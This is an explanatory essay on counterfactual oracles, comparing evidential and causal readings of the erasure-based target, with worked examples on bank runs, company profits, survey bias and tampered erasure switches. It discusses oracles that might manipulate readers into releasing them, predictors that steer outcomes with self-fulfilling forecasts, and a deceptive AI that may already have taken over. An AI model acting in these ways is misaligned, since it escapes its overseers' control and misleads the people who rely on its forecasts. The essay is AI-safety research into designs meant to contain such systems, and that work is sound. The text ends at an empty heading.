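# What If Nobody Reads the Forecast? Evidential and Causal Readings of a Counterfactual Oracle's Target

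## Forecasts that change events, and the proposal to predict an unread answer

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this design because an oracle can affect the world through its answers. People who read a forecast change their plans, which can cause or prevent the forecast event. Asking about an unread forecast is meant to remove that influence.

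### Forecasts of a bank run

The standard example is a bank run. Even a sound bank cannot pay all its depositors on the same day, because it has lent out much of their money. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent until a rumour of insolvency spreads in 1932. Depositors queue for their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

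Banks also fail because they really are insolvent, and it is hard to tell from the queue outside which kind of failure is happening. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes the two by asking what would have happened if the depositors had believed otherwise. Merton's bank would have stayed open if its depositors had thought it sound, whereas an insolvent bank would have failed whatever they thought.

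Now suppose that a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on this case. If the paper prints the probability p, its readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A printed forecast of 30% is slightly too high, because the chance is then 24.6%, and a printed 75% is slightly too low, because the chance is then about 77%. Only 10%, 60% and 90% match the chance they produce. These forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after people have read them and reacted. The bank's books are the same in all three cases, and only the printed number differs.

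Economists long disputed whether a public forecast could be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. When both are single numbers between 0 and 1, the proof can be sketched on a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

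The curve can break, though. Suppose a regulator guarantees all deposits whenever the printed chance of a run exceeds 30%, and the guarantee cuts the actual chance from 50% to 5%. The chance is then 50% if the newspaper prints 30% or less and 5% if it prints more, so no printed number is right. Perdomo (2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*) proves that even with such breaks, one can efficiently find a predictor whose forecasts match outcomes on average, provided it may randomise. Perdomo also shows that such a predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Here it might print 30% on five mornings in nine and slightly more on the other four. Runs would then follow about 30% of the time, as printed, but the regulator would have learned very little from the forecasts.

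The regulator needs to know the 50%, the chance of a run if nobody acts on the forecast. Printing it triggers the guarantee, which probably prevents the run. The forecast then looks badly wrong, but the outcome is good. Holtman makes the same point in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), arguing that people who ask about risks in general want self-defeating prophecies.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

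A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting their true expectation, provided the report does not affect the outcome. One common rule penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasts of 10% and 50% both average 0.25. Since the forecast does not change the weather, any forecast other than 30% has an average penalty above 0.21, and the forecaster does best by reporting 30%.

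With the bank, the proviso fails. Applying the squared penalty to the formula above gives these figures:

| Printed chance of a run | Chance that results | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, although the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 10% and probably fail if it is 90%. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected penalty, even though it is slightly too high, because it makes the run almost certain. A predictor that only minimised its expected penalty would therefore choose 100%.

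This does not depend on the particular formula or on squared penalties. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report scores best), Oesterheld and colleagues construct cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other report scores better. Where there are several self-consistent forecasts, they show that the score favours those at the extremes, because uncertainty lowers the score, so a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable scores better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it stands. Whether a given AI system would steer depends on how its developers trained it. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe procedures that adjust the forecast while holding the outcome fixed. These lead to self-consistent forecasts without selecting among them by score, but a 90% forecast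 reached this way still ruins the bank.

### Hiding a few answers and scoring only those

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people who read it to release the oracle from confinement. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would be safe, but its answers would be useless if it received no reward for answering well. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore separated the occasions when people read the answer from the occasions when the oracle receives a reward.

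Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F, such as a share price in three months, or a variable that is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. After the oracle answers, there is a small probability that the system hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known. This event is called an erasure, written E = 1. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

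Everitt and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), describe the design as the toss of a biased coin that selects either a "read mode" or a "reward mode". In read mode, the answer can affect the world, but no reward depends on the result. The reward depends on the result only in reward mode, when nobody reads the answer and it therefore can't affect the world through readers.

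For the newspaper, this could mean leaving the forecast out on one morning in a hundred and having a machine check it later. The AI system has to answer before the draw, so its best policy is to answer every morning as if the forecast will not appear. It gains nothing by predicting a certain run, because its answer is checked only on mornings when no one reads it, and an unread forecast can't cause a run. In the regulator's case it would answer 50%. On most mornings the paper would print that figure, the guarantee would follow, and the chance of a run would be 5%. The printed forecast would therefore be wrong for the day it appears, which is an accepted consequence of the design.

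The proposal also limits which questions are useful, because the machine can only score what it can observe after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is worth asking only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

They write the oracle's target as E(F|E), the expectation of F given erasure. This notation uses E for two things. In the clearer form E[F | E = 1], the E outside the brackets means "expected value" and the E inside is the erasure. They also describe the target in words, as the value of F to expect in a "counterfactual world where nobody ever saw" the answer. Later authors tended to keep the verbal description. For instance, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) has the oracle optimise its reward in the counterfactual world where no one reads the answer.

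That world is meant to be close to the actual one. The oracle exists and someone has asked it the question, but nobody reads the answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare it with more drastic alternatives, such as a world without the oracle. People in that world would have a reason to build one and ask it the same question, and a world where oracles were ruled out altogether would be so unlike ours that forecasts about it would be less useful.

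### Seeing a low needle and forcing one

The formula and the verbal description sound like the same thing. Whether they are depends on a distinction that a barometer makes plain.

Low air pressure pulls a barometer's needle down and also brings storms. A causal graph of this is a drawing with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. One arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. No arrow joins the needle to the storm, since they go together only because they share a cause.

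Suppose that over 100 days, a barometer's needle is low on 25, a storm comes on 20, and both happen on 15. The conditional probability of a storm given a low needle is the probability of both divided by the probability of a low needle, which is 15/25, or 60%. Conditioning on a low needle means considering only the 25 days when it was low. Because nobody has touched the barometer, a low needle is evidence about the air pressure, and so about the weather.

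Now suppose someone glues the needle to the bottom of the dial for another hundred such days. This is an intervention, usually written do(needle = low). It sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable on the graph while leaving every other relationship alone. Pressure rises and falls as before, and storms come on 20 days in a hundred. The probability of a storm given do(needle = low) is therefore 20%, the same as if one knew nothing about the needle. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses a barometer to draw the same contrast but mistakenly gives the probability of rain after the intervention as zero, although forcing the needle down neither causes nor prevents rain.

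If someone sets a barometer's needle by hand, whether its position still correlates with storms depends on how they choose the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure first and then sets the needle to match. The experimenter chooses freely, but the needle and the storm still go together. If a randomising device picks the setting instead, the correlation disappears. Drug trials assign patients at random for this reason, since otherwise education or health insurance might influence who takes the drug.

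### The question put to the oracle

Like a low needle, an unread forecast can be a sign of trouble without causing it. Suppose the newspaper sometimes fails to appear because of a power cut, and the same power cut shuts down the cash machines and alarms depositors. Then the mornings on which the forecast goes unread are bad for the bank, although the missing forecast does the bank no harm. Conditioning on an unread forecast selects those mornings, along with their power cuts, whereas intervening to keep the forecast from its readers does not affect the electricity supply.

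The question of what will happen if an oracle's answer goes unread therefore has two readings. The evidential reading is E[F | E = 1], the expected outcome among worlds in which the answer goes unread. The causal reading is E[F | do(E = 1)], the expected outcome in this world if the answer is made to go unread and the usual causes of its going unread are left as they were. The formula in the 2017 proposal is evidential, but the proposal's talk of a counterfactual world fits the causal reading better. Drawing the erasures at random reduces the difference between the two, much as the randomising device does with the barometer, but only to the extent that the random draw is what keeps the answer from being read.

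## The two forecasts written out, and the size of the gap

The gap between the two readings depends on what else tends to be happening when an answer goes unread. A small causal graph shows where the gap comes from, and a few lines of algebra give its exact size.

### Two routes through the graph

The graph has five points: the background state, the erasure, the answer, what readers see, and the outcome. The background state, U, is everything, such as the health of the economy or the electricity supply, that is settled before anyone could read the answer and that may affect both whether they read it and the outcome. An arrow runs from U to the erasure, E, because a power cut can keep an answer from its readers, and another runs from U to the outcome, F. Arrows also run from E and the answer, o, to what readers see, because E and o determine it. If E = 0, readers see o, and if E = 1, they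 see nothing. The last arrow runs from what readers see to F, because readers act on what they see.

An erasure blocks the route from the answer to the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as E[F | E = 1, o] = E[F | E = 1] for every answer o. But an erasure does not block the route through U, so erasure and outcome can still be correlated, as a low barometer reading and a storm are.

Let P(u) be the probability the predictor assigns to state u when it answers. Let μ(u) be the expected outcome in state u when the answer goes unread, and let e(u), the erasure propensity, be the probability that it goes unread in that state. Averaging e(u) over the states gives p, the overall probability of erasure.

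### A company and a recession

An invented company makes a profit μ, if nobody reads the profit forecast, of 7 million in normal times and 2 million in a recession. The probability of a recession is 0.2. The probability e that nobody reads the forecast is 0.01 in normal times and 0.10 in a recession, perhaps because the forecast's publisher has then laid off staff and misses deadlines.

Over 1,000 such forecasts, the average numbers would be:

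| | Normal times | Recession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast unread | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Forecast read | 792 | 180 | 972 |
| All forecasts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The evidential forecast is the average profit over the 28 occasions when the forecast went unread. Twenty of them fall in recessions, so the average is (8 × 7 + 20 × 2)/28, or about 3.43 million.

The causal forecast averages over all 1,000 occasions, with the readers removed from each one. Removing them doesn't change the economy, so there are still 800 occasions in normal times and 200 in recessions. The average is (800 × 7 + 200 × 2)/1,000, which is 6 million.

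Both calculations use profits of 7 and 2. They differ only in the weight on a recession, which is 71% in the evidential forecast and 20% in the causal one. The evidential forecast is lower because unread forecasts are more common in recession years.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, describes the contrast as two ways of moving probability out of the worlds that a supposition rules out. Supposing that nobody reads the forecast rules out the 972 occasions with readers. Conditioning spreads their probability over all the remaining worlds in proportion to the probability each already had. Since 20 of the 28 remaining occasions are in recessions, recessions end up with 71% of the total. The other way, which the philosopher David Lewis called imaging, is to move the probability of each excluded world to the permitted worlds closest to it. The closest world to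 a recession in which people read the forecast is the same recession without readers, so the probability of a recession doesn't change. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that intervention and imaging give the same probabilities in every causal model without loops.

### From the counts to a formula

The evidential forecast averages μ(u) over the states, using the probability that each state has given an erasure:

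E[F | E = 1] = Σ P(u | E = 1) μ(u).

Σ is a sum over all states. By Bayes's rule, P(u | E = 1) = P(u) e(u)/p. Each state's weight is therefore multiplied by e(u)/p, so states in which answers often go unread count for more. For a recession the factor is 0.10/0.028, or about 3.6, which raises its weight from 20% to 71%.

The causal forecast uses the original weights, because an intervention cuts the arrow from U to E. In Huber's terms, the background contexts have the same probabilities after any intervention as before it. Hence

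E[F | do(E = 1)] = Σ P(u) μ(u).

The same μ(u) can appear in both formulas because U contains every common cause of the erasure and the outcome. Within a single state, the expected outcome is the same whether an answer happens to go unread or somebody makes it go unread. If answers never go unread in some state, μ(u) for that state cannot be learned from any record. The causal model still defines it and the causal forecast still includes it, but the evidential forecast gives that state no weight.

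To find the gap, put Bayes's rule into the evidential formula:

E[F | E = 1] = Σ P(u) e(u) μ(u) / p.

The sum on the right is the average of the product e(U) μ(U). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The average of e(U) is p, and the average of μ(U) is the causal forecast, so the sum equals Cov(e(U), μ(U)) plus p times the causal forecast. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

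evidential forecast − causal forecast = Cov(e(U), μ(U)) / p.

In the company's case, the average product is 0.8 × 0.01 × 7 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.096, and the product of the averages is 0.028 × 6 = 0.168. The covariance is the difference, −0.072. Dividing it by 0.028 gives −2.57, which equals the evidential forecast of 3.43 minus the causal forecast of 6. The covariance is negative because forecasts go unread more often when profits are low. If they went unread more often in good years, perhaps because contented investors stopped looking, the evidential forecast would be higher than the causal one.

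Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for nonresponse. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives each person in a population a probability of responding. This corresponds to the erasure propensity, because the oracle learns only from erasures, just as a pollster learns only from people who reply. The average among respondents then differs from the population average by roughly the covariance between the response probability and the surveyed quantity, divided by the average response probability. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact version that holds for any data set, however it was collected, and traces the algebra to a 1954 paper on ratio estimators.

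### Dividing by a small number

Designers have a reason to make erasures rare, since every erasure withholds an answer that somebody wanted. But p is the denominator of the gap. The table keeps the company's profits and the chance of a recession as they were and changes only how often the forecast goes unread:

| Unread in normal times | Unread in a recession | p | Evidential forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
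| 50% | 59% | 0.518 | 5.86 | −0.14 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.118 | 5.39 | −0.61 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.028 | 3.43 | −2.57 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0028 | 3.43 | −2.57 |

In each of the top three rows, a recession adds nine percentage points to the chance of an erasure, so the covariance is −0.072. Those nine points hardly matter when about half of all forecasts go unread anyway, but they account for most erasures when almost every forecast would otherwise be read.

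In the bottom row, a recession adds less than one percentage point to the chance that a forecast goes unread, yet the gap is as large as in the row above. The covariance and p have both fallen to a tenth of their former size. The evidential forecast depends on the ratio between the propensities, and in both rows a forecast is ten times as likely to go unread in a recession. Making erasures rarer by the same factor everywhere therefore leaves the gap unchanged. It also makes the problem harder to notice, because someone would have to spot that ten forecasts in a thousand went unread during recessions, compared with one in a thousand at other times.

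Meng also splits the formula into three factors. Applied to the oracle, his version reads

gap = ρ × √((1 − p)/p) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between the erasure and μ(U), and σ is the standard deviation of μ(U), a measure of how much the unread outcome varies with the background state. For the company, with the forecast unread 1% and 10% of the time, the factors are −0.22, 5.9 and 2, and their product is −2.57. With the rates in the bottom row of the table, the correlation is only −0.07, but the middle factor has risen to 18.9.

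The factor σ depends on how much information the predictor already has. A predictor with enough information to determine whether there was a recession would have no uncertainty about μ and would answer 2 or 7 on either reading. The gap comes entirely from the predictor's uncertainty about background facts that the forecast going unread would be evidence about.

The middle factor is about 10 when p is 1%, and Meng shows its effect with an example from the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and telling the pollsters so. With that correlation, replies from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share of the vote no better than a random sample of about 400. The correlation shifts the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of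 400. Collecting more replies of the same kind mostly makes people more confident in the wrong figure.

An oracle's training has the same limitation. More erasures would let it estimate 3.43 more precisely, but they would not move the estimate towards 6, because 3.43 is the correct average for the occasions when the oracle receives a score.

A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed σ√(1/p − 1). Bethlehem works out this limit for two kinds of Dutch survey. When 60% of a random sample responds, the error is at most 0.816 standard deviations. For a website survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, the limit is 8.619 standard deviations. For an oracle whose answer is erased one time in a hundred, it is about 9.95. A real gap would usually be far smaller, because reaching the limit requires the background state to fully determine whether the answer goes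 unread. If the company's forecast went unread in every recession and never otherwise, p would be 0.2 and the limit would be two standard deviations, or 4 million. The evidential forecast would then be 2 million, which is 4 million below the causal one.

### When the gap is zero

The two forecasts agree exactly when the covariance is zero. One such case is independence, where the forecast is equally likely to go unread in every state. Then e(u) always equals p, and the unread occasions are a fair sample of all occasions. This is the reason for deciding erasures by a random draw.

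The covariance is also zero if the unread outcome is the same in every state. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a case like this, training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit when nobody saw the forecast. After a published forecast, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. This confirms that the oracle learns to predict the unread outcome, but the experiment couldn't distinguish the two readings because each company's unread profit never varied.

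The covariance can also be zero even when erasures depend on the state of the world. Suppose the company makes 10 million in a boom, 6 million in normal times and 2 million in a recession, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose also that its forecast goes unread 10% of the time in booms and recessions, and 1% of the time otherwise. The extra booms and recessions among the unread cases cancel out, so both readings forecast an average profit of 6 million.

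That agreement holds only for the average profit. For the probability that the profit will be below 3 million, the causal answer is 20% and the evidential answer is 43%. Meng makes the general point that a data set can be very good for one purpose and useless for another. Zero covariance has to be checked for each question, but if the erasure is independent of the whole background state, the two readings agree on every question.

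### Occasions when somebody read the answer

Someone who has just read a forecast knows that no erasure took place. If they want to know what would have happened without any readers, the relevant states are the ones in which people read forecasts. This gives a third quantity:

Σ P(u | E = 0) μ(u).

In the company's case, 792 of the 972 forecasts with readers fall in normal times and 180 in recessions. Had nobody read them, the average profit on those occasions would have been (792 × 7 + 180 × 2)/972, or about 6.07 million. This average is a little higher than the causal forecast of 6 million because a forecast having been read is slight evidence against a recession.

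The three quantities fit together simply. Every occasion is either one with readers or one without, so for each state

P(u) = p P(u | E = 1) + (1 − p) P(u | E = 0).

Multiplying by μ(u) and summing over the states gives

causal forecast = p × evidential forecast + (1 − p) × Σ P(u | E = 0) μ(u).

With the company's figures, the causal forecast is 0.028 × 3.43 + 0.972 × 6.07 = 6. It always lies between the other two quantities, and when erasures are rare it is very close to the one for occasions with readers.

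This matters for anyone who uses the oracle, since people see its answer only when it isn't hidden. As an estimate of what would have happened if they hadn't seen it, the causal forecast is off by 0.07 million and the evidential forecast by about 2.65 million. Rare erasures therefore make the causal forecast a good guide for the reader, but they don't improve the evidential one.

If erasures are common, even the causal forecast can mislead. Suppose the company's forecast goes unread 9% of the time in normal conditions and 90% of the time in recessions. The evidential forecast is still 3.43 million, because the ratio is still one to ten, and the causal forecast is still 6 million. But someone who reads a forecast can now be almost sure that there is no recession. On the occasions when the forecast is read, the profit the company would have made had it gone unread averages 6.87 million, so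 a reader who accepted the 6 million figure would underestimate that profit.

### "If Oswald didn't" and "if Oswald hadn't"

Ordinary English has two forms of conditional that differ in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) introduces them with a well-known pair about the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
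- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The sentence with "didn't" is indicative, and it is true because somebody killed Kennedy. The sentence with "hadn't" is subjunctive, and as far as anyone knows it is false, because Oswald acted alone. The philosopher Ernest Adams published the original pair in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams worded it differently and called such sentences justified or unjustified, because he denied that conditionals could be true or false.

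Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues represent the indicative and subjunctive conditionals as two operations on one causal graph in *CoBe*, their set of test questions for language models. In the graph, a shot by Oswald and a shot by someone else are both possible causes of Kennedy's death. For the indicative, they hold the death fixed and condition on Oswald not shooting, so someone else must have. For the subjunctive, they keep the fact that nobody else fired and intervene to stop Oswald. They let the death change because it is an effect of the shot, and Kennedy lives.

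The company's forecast gives a similar pair of sentences. A historian who finds no sign that anyone read last year's forecast may reasonably think, "If nobody read it, there was probably a recession", because 71% of unread forecasts fall in recessions. But a historian who knows that people did read it shouldn't think, "If nobody had read it, there would probably have been a recession", because an unread forecast doesn't cause a recession, and the probability that a recession occurred is only about 19%. The match with the Kennedy sentences is imperfect because everyone knows how the assassination turned out, while the oracle's outcome is still to come. But in both cases we let the background facts change to fit the supposition when we use the indicative, and hold them fixed when we use the subjunctive.

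Strictly, a subjunctive statement about a forecast that people did read corresponds to 6.07 million rather than to the causal forecast of 6 million. Raghavan and colleagues describe Pearl's three steps: taking account of what actually happened, intervening, and working out the consequences. If one knows only that somebody read the forecast, these steps give Σ P(u | E = 0) μ(u). Before the draw, there is nothing yet to take account of, so the same steps give the causal forecast.

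Philosophers disagree about whether the subjunctive always has the causal meaning, so developers can't settle the matter just by choosing their words carefully. Adams proposed that a subjunctive conditional is as assertable as its second half was probable, given its first half, before one learned that the first half was false. This gives the right result for Kennedy, because someone who hadn't yet heard about the shooting would have thought an assassination by anybody else very unlikely. For the company, it gives the evidential forecast of 3.43 million, which was the expected profit given that the forecast went unread, before anyone knew whether it would have readers. That is the wrong result if the speaker means the causal reading. The interventionist account of conditionals, on which one first cuts the arrows into the supposed event, gives the causal forecast instead. The two accounts agree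 about the Kennedy example, so it can't be used to decide between them.

Some subjunctive sentences are also plainly about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and a man called Jones. The director might explain why Jones was brought in for questioning by saying that if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones. This would mean that the evidence at the time pointed to one or the other, not that Jones was standing by to shoot if Oswald failed to.

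In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) find the same ambiguity in a question about a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. One can ask whether the student would have passed if *forced* to attend, or if *observed* to attend. A student who attends unprompted may well be more diligent, so the chance of passing could be higher in the second case even if the class is useless. Park and colleagues count both questions as counterfactual and argue that a theory of counterfactuals doesn't need interventions. On their usage, an oracle that gave the evidential forecast could be called a "counterfactual oracle" just as correctly as one that gave the causal forecast.

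Language models have trouble with the distinction even when the intended meaning is clear to people. Raghavan and colleagues asked models to rewrite 2,377 short stories to show what would have happened if some detail had been different. The leading models they tested, since replaced by newer ones, scored 53.94% on average. In one story, a professor has noticed that the night sky is always clear when he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky stayed clear.

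## What an unread answer reveals about the world

A predictor that forecasts the worlds in which an answer goes unread has to consider why nobody reads it. The covariance formula summarizes all the possible reasons in one number for each background state, the propensity e(u). Some of those reasons suggest a worse outcome for whatever the oracle is forecasting and some suggest a better one, while a properly random switch gives no evidence either way.

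### Reasons why nobody reads a forecast

Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of a run on an average morning when nobody reads the newspaper's forecast. The newspaper's random switch omits the forecast on one morning in a hundred, and on those mornings the chance of a run is still 2%.

What an outage implies depends on how far it reaches. A jammed printing press affects only the newspaper, but a regional power cut also shuts down the cash machines. Indifferent readers are usually a good sign, because people stop reading the banking page after years without trouble at the banks. Distracted readers are harder to interpret, since the distraction could be a football final or a flood. Sabotage is a bad sign because the saboteur probably has a motive. A bank manager, for example, might know the bank is insolvent and want another day to move money abroad. The newspaper may also have closed down, perhaps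 in a slump that threatens the bank too. A power cut ends within hours, but a slump still affects depositors months later, so closure matters more for long-range forecasts.

With invented rates, 100,000 mornings might look like this:

| Why nobody read the forecast | Mornings | Chance of a run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switch | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Outage | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Indifferent or distracted readers | 600 | 1% | 6 |
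| Sabotage | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Newspaper closed | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| All unread forecasts | 1,800 | 3.6% | 64 |

The evidential forecast is 3.6%, and the causal forecast is 2%, the same as in the top row. Sabotage accounts for only 20 of the 1,800 unread forecasts, but 12 of the 64 runs happened on those 20 mornings, so a rare cause can matter a lot if it coincides with extreme outcomes. If the newspaper had no switch, the other causes would leave 800 mornings with unread forecasts and 44 runs, and the evidential forecast would rise to 5.5%.

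How alarming an unread answer is also depends on what other information the predictor has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictors that people steer by supplying an observation and asking what goes with it. In one example, the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If its data also showed that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead, because it could rule out the ordinary explanation. Similarly, an unread forecast means little if its readers are careless, but if they hadn't missed one in the previous ten years, something has probably happened to them.

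### A disaster that keeps the readers away

In an invented example, an oracle forecasts the share price of a company that runs a port. There is a 1% chance that a disaster, such as an earthquake, strikes after the oracle answers and before the staff would read the answer. If a disaster strikes, there is a 90% chance that the answer goes unread. Otherwise the chance is 0.1%. The price will be 50 after a disaster and 100 otherwise, whether or not anybody reads the forecast.

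By Bayes's rule,

P(disaster | unread) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.009 / 0.00999 ≈ 0.90.

The evidential forecast is therefore about 0.90 × 50 + 0.10 × 100, or 55. The causal forecast leaves the chance of a disaster at 1%, so it is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 100, or 99.5.

Supposing something about the staff's morning changes the probability of an earthquake the night before, because conditioning on an event can change the probabilities of earlier events as well as later ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday.

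Now suppose the 0.001 comes from a random switch that is equally likely to fire whether or not there has been a disaster. Over 100,000 forecasts, the switch fires 100 times, once after a disaster and 99 times otherwise. The average price in those 100 cases is (1 × 50 + 99 × 100)/100, which is 99.5. Conditioning on "the switch fired" therefore gives the same number as the causal reading, although the calculation involves no intervention. "Nobody read it" is a broader event that also includes 899 answers that went unread only because of a disaster. A designer who wants 99.5 should make the automatic system score the oracle only when the switch has fired, and discard all other unread answers.

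A later version of the counterfactual oracle shows how easily the two events are conflated. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces the reward with plain sequence prediction, in which the oracle sees a series of observations and predicts the next one. If its prediction will stay hidden, the series also contains a special message, e, for "erasure". The oracle always predicts as if e had just arrived. Armstrong requires that, after e, the next observation not depend on the prediction, and explains the result as what would have happened "had we not seen" the prediction.

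That requirement still allows e to be evidence about the world. If e appeared whenever the port's staff failed to read the forecast, the oracle would predict 55, which would be a poor estimate of what would have happened if they hadn't seen it.

The same weakness affects Armstrong's proposed test, which compares the oracle's predictions with and without e to see how manipulative a prediction could be. For the port, the prediction would be 99.5 without e and 55 with it. The difference of 44.5 would suggest that the forecast has a very large influence on the share price, when it has none. With a random switch, both predictions would be 99.5, and the test would correctly show no influence.

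### Asking a second oracle

Rubi and Johannes expect operators who don't get an answer to ask again, perhaps in different words, because they will want an answer to everything they ask. The outcome after an erasure would then come from a world where people had read an answer to much the same question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw a version of this. They warn against asking a second oracle the question after the first one's answer has been hidden. If the first oracle expects this, it may assume in its forecast that people read the second oracle's answer. They want the expected outcome when both answers go unread, which they write as E(F|E₁,E₂).

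On the evidential reading, this makes the disaster problem worse. Suppose the port has two oracles with independent switches, and a disaster has a 0.9 probability of keeping the staff from reading either answer. Without a disaster, both switches fire only one time in a million. The probability of a disaster given two unread answers is then about 99.99%, and the evidential forecast falls from 55 to 50.01. With a third or fourth oracle, it would be even rarer for all the answers to go unread without a disaster. Conditioning on both switches firing, rather than on two unread answers, still gives a forecast of 99.5, provided only chance can make both fire.

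### A switch that somebody can force

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same remedy for predictors in general. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, they consider asking for a forecast of a world in which people ignore the predictor's output. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, and if they did, the most likely explanation might be that a deceptive AI had already taken over. They prefer instead to have people commit in advance to let a random number decide whether they look. The predictor's information would include this commitment, so a world in which people kept to it wouldn't be strange. Someone could then ask for a forecast on the condition that the number came up "ignore".

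They also warn that conditioning on observations cannot guarantee that the number was truly random. Suppose a genuine random erasure has a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that there is one chance in 10,000 that somebody can tamper with the switch, and that such a person forces an erasure half the time. A million trials would then produce about one genuine erasure and 50 forced ones, so tampering would cause about 98% of erasures even though it is very rare.

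If the share price is 20 when there is a tamperer and 100 otherwise, the evidential forecast is about 21.6. The causal forecast is 99.99, because intervening on the erasure leaves the chance of a tamperer at one in 10,000. Conditioning on "the switch fired" no longer helps, since the switch's log has the same entry in all 51 cases. Conditioning on "the switch fired by chance" would help, but a predictor of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe can be conditioned only on what some record could show. The available records would be the log and perhaps an inspector's certificate for the switch, which a capable tamperer could also forge.

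Making genuine erasures more common helps much more:

| Chance of a genuine erasure | Genuine, per million | Forced, per million | Share forced | Evidential forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | 98% | 21.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% | 73.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 99.6 |

In the company's case, making erasures rarer by the same factor in every state left the gap unchanged. Here the gap grows as erasures become rarer, because how often someone tampers doesn't depend on how often the switch fires by itself. Hiding one answer in a hundred leaves fewer answers to read than hiding one in a million, but it keeps the switch firing by itself a much likelier explanation for an erasure than tampering.

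### Improbable conditions and strange explanations

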